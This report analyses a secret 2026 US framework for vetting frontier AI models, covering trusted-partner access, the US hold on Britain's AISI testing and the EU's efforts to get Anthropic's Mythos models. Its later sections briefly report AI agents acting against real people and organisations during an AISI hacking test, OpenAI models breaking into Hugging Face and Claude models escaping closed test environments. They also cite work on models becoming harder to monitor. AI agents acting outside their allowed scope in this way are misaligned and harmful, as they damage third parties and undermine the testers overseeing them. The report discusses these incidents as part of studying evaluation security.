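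Axios wrote that, under the security rules, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but it did not specify whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's staff. If so, a company could lose the use of its best model for a month, even for research, and the first weeks of a delay would set the company back far more than Zvi Mowshowitz assumed when he called them mostly "free". But the order calls for protection against insider leaks while the government has access, so the limit may well apply to government staff instead.

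It is also unclear who would run the secure storage, and so whether developers would have to hand over copies of their weights.

### The exemption for open-weight models

Axios reported that the framework explicitly avoids restricting open-weight models after release. This is practical because nobody can recall a downloaded model. That reason doesn't explain why the review leaves out these models before release, when an American developer could still give agencies an early copy. According to Mitchell's anonymous sources, officials told companies that they might add open-weight models to the review later.

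*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. Nolan pointed out that the exemption covers the models Washington worries about most, the open-weight releases from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But those companies would have little reason to volunteer for an NSA-led review even if the framework included them, so the exemption matters mainly to American developers such as Nvidia.

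Nvidia had good access to the officials involved. Its staff took part in the August 4 meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the week before. None of the reports links those meetings to the exemption.

Developers of open-weight models avoid a month of review, which could help them catch up with the leaders, but they may not gain much from this. Nolan found that some worried that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", and that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

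### Who chooses the trusted partners

Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen the members of Daybreak. In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter said the administration had begun to dictate who could use the newest models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One person said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future releases.

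A person familiar with the plans also told CNBC that the White House would approve recipients through the clearinghouse, which it had launched that week as Gold Eagle. This would greatly expand the clearinghouse's job, because the executive order gave it no part in choosing who receives a model.

Officials had already influenced who got Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, so the change was less sudden than it sounds. In July, CNBC's sources described a general practice in place of these separate interventions.

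A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' AI releases. The official told CNBC that testing and meetings were voluntary and repeated the position from the GPT-5.6 dispute that companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release. This does not clearly answer the report, which was about who receives a model first, because officials could leave the launch date to the developer and still remove a bank from the list of early users.

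The October index is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of the denial. According to Bot Mutiny, it lists 28 records, mostly emails to AI developers, that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists sent to ONCD. It therefore seems that developers proposed customers and officials cleared them. That is closer to Sam Altman's description of approval "customer by customer" than to OpenAI's later account of informal feedback, though the index does not show whether officials rejected anyone.

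The records run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were already clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework, when there were no agreed rules for choosing them.

The order contains no criteria for trusted partners, and the Federation of American Scientists described their selection as an internal process of government agencies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A hospital group that wanted early access, for instance, could improve its security, join Gold Eagle, ask its AI supplier to nominate it or lobby ONCD, but nothing published explained which of these would help or why an application had failed.

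### Whether an allied government can qualify

It is not publicly known whether foreign governments can qualify as trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported in August that this was unclear even after the industry briefings. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not respond to several requests. On October 13, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered the question of whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

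The little indirect evidence available is discouraging for allies. Lutnick's June 26 list for Mythos 5 contained only American organisations. If officials now work from developers' customer lists, a foreign bank could appear on one. But Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and is not an ordinary customer, so it might not appear unless a developer added it specially.

Because the framework is unpublished, allied governments that do not receive a model cannot tell whether the framework forbids sharing it, an official objected, or the developer was being cautious. Each case would call for a different response, and pressing the company would help only in the last.

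### How secret rules may favour large companies

Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on September 9, asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest AI companies could shape the market in those companies' favour and let them capture their regulator.

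The companies that have read the rules have the first advantage. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those with the details. Accounts differ on how far smaller companies were included. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that a variety of smaller companies attended on August 4. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, found that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations. Both may be right if officials included a few small companies and left out most.

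Those companies can also prepare for the rules in advance. Suppose two developers each finish a powerful model on September 1. The first knew the storage and logging requirements and already meets them, so the agencies start work at once and its partners receive the model by October 1. The second learns the requirements only when it contacts the government and needs three weeks to meet them, so its partners wait until October 22, even though the two models are equally safe. The second developer could skip the voluntary review, but that would be risky after the June export controls.

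Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described a related industry worry that companies without a briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be joining. The review would then miss some of the models it was meant to cover.

Large companies can also lobby for a place on the list. When Anthropic controlled access to Mythos, organisations lobbied Anthropic. Now a bank may need support from both its AI supplier and the government. This favours banks with Washington offices and large AI contracts. The Center for American Progress also warned of outright favouritism, imagining a president who holds back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

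The argument that secrecy favors incumbents is weaker for most small developers than its supporters suggest. Axios' sources expected the framework to exclude companies with less advanced systems, and a company that will never face a review loses little by not knowing its terms. None of the critics has identified a company that lost business because of the secrecy. The argument is strongest for a newcomer approaching the frontier, which can't tell when the rules will start to apply to it, and for customers competing with each other for early access. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, emphasized that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones. The rules also delay those companies' releases, which partly offsets their advantage.

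### Reasons for secrecy and the replies

The administration has said little in public about its reasons for withholding the framework. Mitchell's sources cited national security and said the document was still changing. A White House official told Axios that even if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). In that remark, the official asserted a right to withhold the framework without explaining what harm publishing it would do.

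There is a better case for keeping parts of the framework secret. A developer that knew the exact hacking test could train a model to score just below the threshold. Attackers could use a list of trusted partners to find the organisations that hold the most powerful models. Anthropic also kept the names of most of its Glasswing members private. And a developer's customer list is a trade secret.

None of this justifies hiding the whole document. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that officials might have to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works", Mitchell reported. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposed that officials keep their tests classified but publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers could tell whether to expect a review. The government could similarly publish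 the criteria for trusted partners without naming any partner.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compared the situation to banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. The comparison fits well because American bank regulators publish their rules but keep individual examination results confidential.

The claim that the framework is still changing does little to justify keeping it secret. Agencies routinely publish rules and amend them later, and companies that rely on an old version need to know when it changes. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, wrote that testing companies in a "black box" violates the rule of law.

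Secrecy also makes the government's own work harder to check. CAISI was told to pause publishing its findings while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said that without the framework or the evaluations, the public cannot judge whether the benchmarks are any good.

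### From records request to refusal

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone ask for federal records. Hammond argued that the agencies had no executive privilege and that final decisions like this one were "textbook public records". On August 7 Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit group, also requested the complete text.

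Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the lawsuit the group filed on September 1 against ONCD, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The group argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could use them, without congressional oversight. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the group asked the court to order disclosure by September 30.

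The first records arrived by mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, counted 132 pages, with nearly everything of substance blacked out. The pages showed little beyond the involvement of two senior White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, told Marcus that rules known only to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

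Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four items:

- the text of the framework
- the terms that AI companies receive for joining Gold Eagle
- the documents identifying trusted partners
- the legal authority for the framework and for Gold Eagle

Narrowing the request did not help. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the administration had declined to release key documents despite a September agreement with the group. In its October 30 letter, ONCD withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, and the index lists nothing described as terms for joining Gold Eagle.

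The government claimed three exemptions for the framework itself. The first covers national security, and the government warned in the letter of "grave damage" from disclosure. That exemption protects only properly classified information, but in August the White House official had defended withholding the framework as though it were unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or only parts of it may be secret. If only parts are secret, the government would normally have to release the rest, but it says it cannot reasonably separate any of it.

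The second exemption relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The third protects presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberation. Protection for deliberation is meant for discussions before a decision, so it fits poorly with a framework that the White House called complete on August 3.

In response to the request about legal authority, the government pointed to a draft executive order dated May 24, three days after Trump called off the first signing. It also withheld this draft, which includes discussion of authorities between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The published order cites no statute for the review, so this discussion may be the best account of why officials think they can run one. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions among the documents it reviewed in early November.

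## The hold on Britain's AI Security Institute and its reversal

In August 2026, it was still unclear whether an allied government could get a covered model early under the US framework. In September, White House officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had reviewed them. Anthropic had by then already launched one model without sending it to AISI. Officials reportedly dropped the request within weeks, but it is still the clearest case of domestic-first access because they put an ally's testers behind their own and gave reasons for doing so.

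### Mythos 5.1 launches without a British test

On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Anyone could use Fable 5.1. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow specialist work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to vetted organisations, all of them American at launch. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to add "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". Security teams can now apply for Mythos 5.1 through the Cyber Verification Program, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page on its Mythos models.

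The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper found that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before release. AISI could query Fable 5.1 from September 1, like everyone else, but Fable's safeguards block some of the hacking requests that a tester needs to try, and any findings would have come too late to change anything before the launch.

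The restriction to American organisations does not fully explain the decision. Mythos 5 had also been limited to approved US organisations since late June, yet AISI was still testing it in July.

Either of two pauses in cyber testing might have kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI without any pressure from Washington. AI agents in those July tests attempted a hacking exercise with open internet access and some safety filters off. An agent acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. eWeek reported that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations as well.

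Around the start of September, AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Anthropic gave no reason for treating Mythos 5.1 differently. Politico's report later that month made White House pressure the more likely cause.

### The request from the White House

On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had asked the two companies to hold new models back from AISI. It cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

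The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to be sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) also quoted the official's blunter explanation, "Because they're American companies", and the claim that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

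That claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier releases. AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 before its June launch and GPT-6 Astra only weeks before the request. The official could still be right if American agencies received each model first and AISI received it later, but before launch. No public account establishes which government received them first. If there was such a policy, it left AISI time to test those models but not Mythos 5.1.

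Executive Order 14409 did not require the hold. ONCD asked for something that the order's text had left to developers.

Politico reported that Anthropic seemed to have complied, though the company declined to comment. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and it is not publicly known whether it withheld anything. Two days before the story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, though the article's headline has only that the companies "could" withhold models.

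Both companies could legally have refused the request, but they knew that the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's best models off the market in June. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, later described the reversal as letting developers share models with Britain "without running afoul" of the administration. That wording implies that ignoring the request had carried some risk.

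### Britain's response and the reversal

AISI did not publicly attack the companies. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. Earlier, after the Financial Times story, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. The spokesperson added that "these risks do not stop at national borders", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

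Britain had few other options. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out that giving AISI the power to demand models would take legislation. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and called for mandatory independent testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thought it "unserious" to base British AI strategy on AISI for more than another two years. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

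On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarised the newspaper's account, which credited private lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. AISI would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. September's reports had named only the first two, so the hold may have been wider than Politico knew. If it covered Google DeepMind, the official's point about "American companies" was being applied to a laboratory headquartered in London.

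Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment to Reuters, so at first the only public evidence for the reversal was one newspaper's report. The day after that report appeared, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described CAISI, under its new name, as a partner and said that AISI was "not seeking to mandate requirements". In a speech that day, Narayan was due to say that developers could not be left to regulate themselves.

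| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 4 | AISI publishes its report on the July incident |
| September 1 | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1, which AISI has not received |
| Around September 1 | AISI tests GPT-6 Astra before its release |
| September 24 | Politico reports ONCD's request |
| October 1 | AISI announces that it can resume most evaluations |
| October 11 | The Telegraph reports the reversal |
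| December 2 | AISI publishes results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the hold at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI waited longer than that, since Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days by October 11, already longer than the executive order's 30-day window.

AISI's later work is better evidence that access resumed. On October 23, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside AISI's independent report on the same events, so the two were still cooperating. On December 2, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presented results from pre-deployment testing. The models tested included a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. AISI had therefore received the next Mythos model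 before its launch, in a less restricted form than customers get. The newest model in the study is identified only by the code name DERWENT, and AISI has not disclosed who made it.

### Securing American systems first

The case for giving domestic agencies access first starts from a government's duty to its own citizens. If a new model can break into a power company's network, American officials want to know which American networks are exposed before more people have the model. Unlike AISI, they also answer to American voters if something goes wrong.

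This would justify a delay if AISI's tests got in the way of that work, for instance by taking up a developer's time or computing power. Close cooperation does take up engineers' time, but one more testing team is a much smaller burden than the 70 companies whose access officials opposed in April.

Otherwise the two governments can work in parallel, with CISA searching American federal networks while AISI tests the model in London. British hospitals and American agencies run many of the same operating systems and browsers, so fixing a software flaw that AISI reports can protect both. Fixing a weakness in the model's safeguards can protect even more people, because the developer can correct it once for all users.

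In a more hard-headed version of the argument, US officials might worry that British intelligence would learn of a flaw in American systems before they did. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped AISI strengthen its security. But the two countries' intelligence agencies are unusually close, and the official did not give this worry as a reason.

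Every version of the argument is weak for Mythos 5.1. People around the world could use Fable 5.1, which runs on the same model, from the first day. If American systems were not yet ready, they depended on Fable's safeguards for protection. AISI specialises in finding ways around safeguards, so withholding Mythos, the less guarded version, from AISI made it harder for a friendly government to check Fable's.

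The official's other reason was that the developers are American, which is a claim about who has the right to get access first. This objection does not depend on how dangerous a model is or how well AISI would protect it, so AISI could not resolve it through any improvement.

### The risk of a leak

Every new recipient adds some risk. Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks that arise when outsiders test a model, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that lasts longer than it should. They studied private evaluators, but a government tester can fail in the same ways. However, a tester who only sends questions to a developer's servers has no copy of the weights to lose.

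Adding one more recipient raises the risk of a leak more when there are few recipients than when there are many. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Going from two recipients to three would raise it from about 2% to 3%, an increase of half. With 100 recipients it would already be 63%, and one more would add less than half a percentage point.

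The leak argument is therefore strongest when only a few agencies have the model, and weakest after a developer has started giving it to companies. Lutnick's list for Mythos 5 had more than 100 organisations. If the list for Mythos 5.1 was anywhere near as long, keeping AISI off it did little to prevent a leak. This assumes that AISI is about as secure as the other recipients. A much less secure tester would add much more risk.

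AISI's record on that point is mixed. In the July incident, it let agents act on the open internet without monitoring them well enough to stop them. This was a serious failure to contain a model's behaviour, but AISI did not report that anyone had stolen a model. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later. It then tightened its control of internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

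American officials could reasonably have asked developers to keep the most dangerous models from AISI until it finished those repairs. That request would have ended around October 1 and covered only hacking tests. But the official did not mention the incident in the reported explanation, and a policy that applies to "every" new model cannot be a response to it.

American organisations had comparable failures. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and in September Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during tests that were supposed to be closed. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies do not have the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Irving is not neutral about AISI, but developers keep the full weights of every model they make, so a spy would have good reason to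 start with them.

### What a short delay costs

A delay of 17 days is minor for some purposes. A tester can still study a model after its launch and publish the results. AISI can also work fast. It released its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Britain would lose little if American agencies needed only a few days' head start and the developer then gave AISI two weeks of access before launch.

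The hold does much more harm if the developer does not move its launch date. Suppose a model is ready for testing 30 days before launch and American agencies have exclusive access for the first 25. AISI then has five days to test it, and the developer has no time before launch to fix a serious problem found on the last day. By comparison, AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 took more than two months.

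New models also replace old ones quickly. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored higher than Mythos 5.1 on two of the cybersecurity tests whose results Anthropic has published, by 67.6% to 61.7% and by 81.3% to 78.3%. A tester that is always a month behind may spend much of its time on a model that the developer has already surpassed with a newer one.

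The United States also loses AISI as a second check on products that Americans use. Suppose a new model has ten serious flaws and each government's testers would find six of them. Together they would find 8.4 on average if the flaws each team missed were unrelated, but only six if both teams thought alike and used the same methods. The real benefit is somewhere between. Several evaluators, including some in the United States, already use AISI's testing software, so the two teams are not fully independent. But their work for OpenAI in 2025 found quite different flaws.

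AISI is also the larger of the two institutes. News Times put its government backing at £360 million, compared with about $10 million for CAISI in 2026. The figures are not directly comparable, since the British one is not for a single year and CAISI's budget excludes the NSA, whose hacking expertise and secret intelligence AISI cannot match. Still, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who called the handling of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent", judged that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. Officials who make AISI wait give up some of the best free help available to them.

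The case for a general rule that American agencies get access first is therefore weak. A brief hold for a specific reason is easier to justify, for instance while a tester fixes a known security problem or a software maker patches a dangerous flaw that the model has just found.

### Three ways to arrange the tests

American and British testers could share the period before a launch in at least three ways. The table assumes that a developer allows 30 days and that American agencies would need 20 of those days if they went first.

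| Design | American testers | British testers | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US first | Days 1 to 20 | Days 21 to 30 | Fewer people have the model in the first weeks | Little time to fix what AISI finds |
| Simultaneous | Days 1 to 30 | Days 1 to 30 | Two independent checks of the same risks | More work for the developer, and earlier exposure to leaks |
| Divided, with shared results | Days 1 to 30, on some risks | Days 1 to 30, on the others | Deeper work on each risk | Only one check of each, and each side depends on the other to share |

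Under a US-first design, American officials learn what the model can do before any foreign government and can warn the owners of exposed systems. This works tolerably if the American review has a firm deadline and the launch waits for AISI's test. In September the review had no published deadline, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's test.

Simultaneous testing is closest to the 2025 arrangement, in which, according to AISI, the companies gave testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Neither team has to wait for the other, and the developer can compare their findings while it still has time to act on them. The developer does have to support two sets of testers at once, each with its own questions and security requirements. A small developer might struggle with that, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both done it.

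Dividing the testing between the two countries would save effort. The NSA and CAISI might test models' hacking abilities, where classified knowledge helps most, while AISI tested for biological misuse and studied the behaviour of AI agents. Each team could then have only the access its task required, which would limit what it could leak. The two countries also have some common methods to build on. They belong to a network of ten institutes and governments that completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

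Sharing the results would be harder. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and CAISI was told to pause publication of its findings. If AISI gave up hacking tests and the Americans then withheld their results, Britain would know less about the main danger than it does now. Dividing the testing would also leave only one team checking each area, so a flaw that team missed would be more likely to reach the public.

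Simultaneous testing is the best default for models from large developers. It doesn't require either government to promise to share secrets, and it keeps the independent check that makes a second institute worth having. The two teams could still divide the slowest work once both had run a basic set of tests. American officials could keep the power to request a short hold, provided they gave a reason and an end date.

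It is not publicly known which design the October reversal restored. The Telegraph reported that developers may give AISI models before release, and AISI's test of Mythos 5.2 confirms that at least one developer has done so. But American agencies could have had that model for weeks before AISI received it.

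## How other countries responded to delayed access

Britain's testing institute had worked with American developers for years before September 2026, so it had a relationship to restore. Most other governments had no such relationship when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The European Union spent the next five months trying to get a Mythos model for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

### The EU's long wait for Mythos

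OpenAI moved faster than Anthropic, giving the European Commission access to a new model in May. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI for Countries, said the company wanted to help Europe defend its institutions and utilities. That same month, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA staff about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission had already met with Anthropic four or five times by then, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

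Regnier also hinted that the Commission could compel access to Mythos. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate models itself or through independent experts. Once the office's enforcement powers began in August, he said, the Commission would "ensure" that it got the model if it needed to. But as RUSI pointed out, developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator.

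Commission officials were due in San Francisco on May 28 to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos (Bloomberg, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which would make it the first EU body with access to the model (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, a source told Agence Europe (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

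The Commerce Department then imposed export controls on June 12. The EU probably lost only an offer of access that day, although several accounts, including Chatham House's, describe it as losing access it already had. The Commission stated on July 1 that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

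European officials objected mainly to being treated like adversaries. The Commission warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She told Bloomberg in late June that the EU had discussed the ban during a top policymaker's trip to Washington, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*. She had also raised it with the Trump administration herself, and the EU had been speaking with Anthropic. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) described the EU as having to negotiate with the US government, which could switch the model off,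 instead of with the model's maker.

On September 10, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. He credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not mention the AI Office's new powers, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic had released the model to its first partners three months earlier, and nine days before Regnier's announcement it had launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, only for American organisations.

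The export controls account for 18 days of this wait. Talks over security terms, and Anthropic's coordination with US officials after the controls ended, probably took up much of the rest. Executive Order 14409's 30-day window did not add to the wait, because Anthropic launched Mythos 5 before the agencies had set up the order's procedure.

The EU's AI Act would have been little help in June even if its enforcement powers had already taken effect. An EU order would not have released Anthropic from a US licence requirement, so the company could have faced conflicting demands from the EU and the US. The Act's evaluation powers also only allow regulators to test a model, and do not entitle a European power company to use one on its own networks.

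### Agreements with more than one developer

ENISA had access to OpenAI's latest frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, during the wait before Anthropic supplied Mythos 5.

Canada and Japan also had arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Organisations in each country joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing on June 2, and by June 22 OpenAI had set up access partnerships with both countries through Daybreak. Having a second supplier was useful in June because the export controls named only Anthropic's models. It offered less protection against the American government itself, which within two weeks of the controls asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

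Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from the British test of Mythos Preview (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). A country can learn test methods from Britain without having the model, but it needs access to the model to check its own systems.

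Others had already proposed that middle powers build models together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) describes one such plan, written by a group that includes the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The group warned that countries without their own frontier models, or the hardware to train them, would have to choose between "dependence and weakness". The warning came five months before Mythos Preview, so the desire for independence predates the access disputes of 2026.

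### Money for European models

Virkkunen argued that the June cut-off "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" and urged quick adoption of measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology. The Commission had recently announced a package of such measures, including an open-source strategy and a proposed law to expand Europe's computing infrastructure. Proposals of that size take months to prepare, so the cut-off did not prompt them, but it gave their supporters a new argument.

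In December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the largest joint project, the European Future AI Initiative, with the European Commission. They will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and lists reducing reliance on American and Chinese providers as an aim. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027. Until then, and probably for some time afterwards, it can't replace an American model that arrives late.

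Eight large European companies promised to work together on AI projects. French President Emmanuel Macron said Europeans had "no other choice" but to speed up, according to *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* in Hürriyet Daily News.

### The substitution argument

Critics of the American restrictions expect foreign customers to make a similar choice. If US models arrive late, or if Washington can withdraw them overnight, a bank in Singapore or a ministry in Chile has a reason to choose a domestic model or a Chinese open-weight one instead. American developers would lose the sale. The United States would also lose influence, because the customer would build its software, train its staff and set its security rules around non-American technology.

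RUSI made this argument soon after the June cut-off, and RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warned that the restrictions could help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models abroad. The law firm HSF Kramer questioned whether businesses outside the United States should rely on American AI that could suddenly become unavailable, and advised companies to review their contracts and prepare contingency plans.

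The White House framework may add to the effect because it exempts open-weight models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the exemption could help Chinese developers. American officials have considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models, including making US companies that host them liable and issuing an official advisory against them. Such measures would mainly affect users in the United States, though, and the customers at issue here are abroad.

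### Evidence of switching

There is good evidence that Chinese open-weight models are popular abroad. RUSI reported that Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. Singapore's national AI programme was building on Qwen, and Huawei was marketing DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

It is much harder to show that American delays caused this. Download counts don't show whether users gave up an American product, or even whether they ran the model. Many people choose open models to save money or to adapt them to a local language. RUSI also listed regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and Falcon in the Middle East. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview, so that project at least cannot be a response to the year's restrictions.

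Better evidence would be cancelled contracts, or a fall in foreign use of American models after June 12 that continued once Fable 5 came back. American developers do not publish detailed lists of their foreign customers, and none of the critics cited such a fall. The best documented case is counterevidence. ENISA kept asking for Mythos and used OpenAI's models in the meantime rather than a Chinese model, so an American competitor gained most from Anthropic's absence.

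American companies take the fear of a cut-off seriously. After President Trump's tariff announcements in 2025, Microsoft publicly promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. A company is unlikely to make that promise unless it thinks customers might leave, or at least demand better terms.

### Whether a delay is longer than the gap

The main reply to the substitution argument is that waiting gives foreign customers a better model than switching does, provided the delay is shorter than the gap between the American frontier and the best open-weight alternative. If the American model arrives *d* months late and the alternative trails the frontier by *g* months, a customer who waits ends up *g* − *d* months ahead of one who switches.

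On Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate of a nine-month American lead over Chinese developers, even the EU's wait for Mythos 5 left a considerable margin.

| Delay | Length | Lead left, if open-weight models trail by nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of GPT-5.6 | 13 days | About 8½ months |
| Executive Order 14409's window | Up to 30 days | About 8 months |
| ENISA's wait for Mythos 5 | About 3 months | About 6 months |

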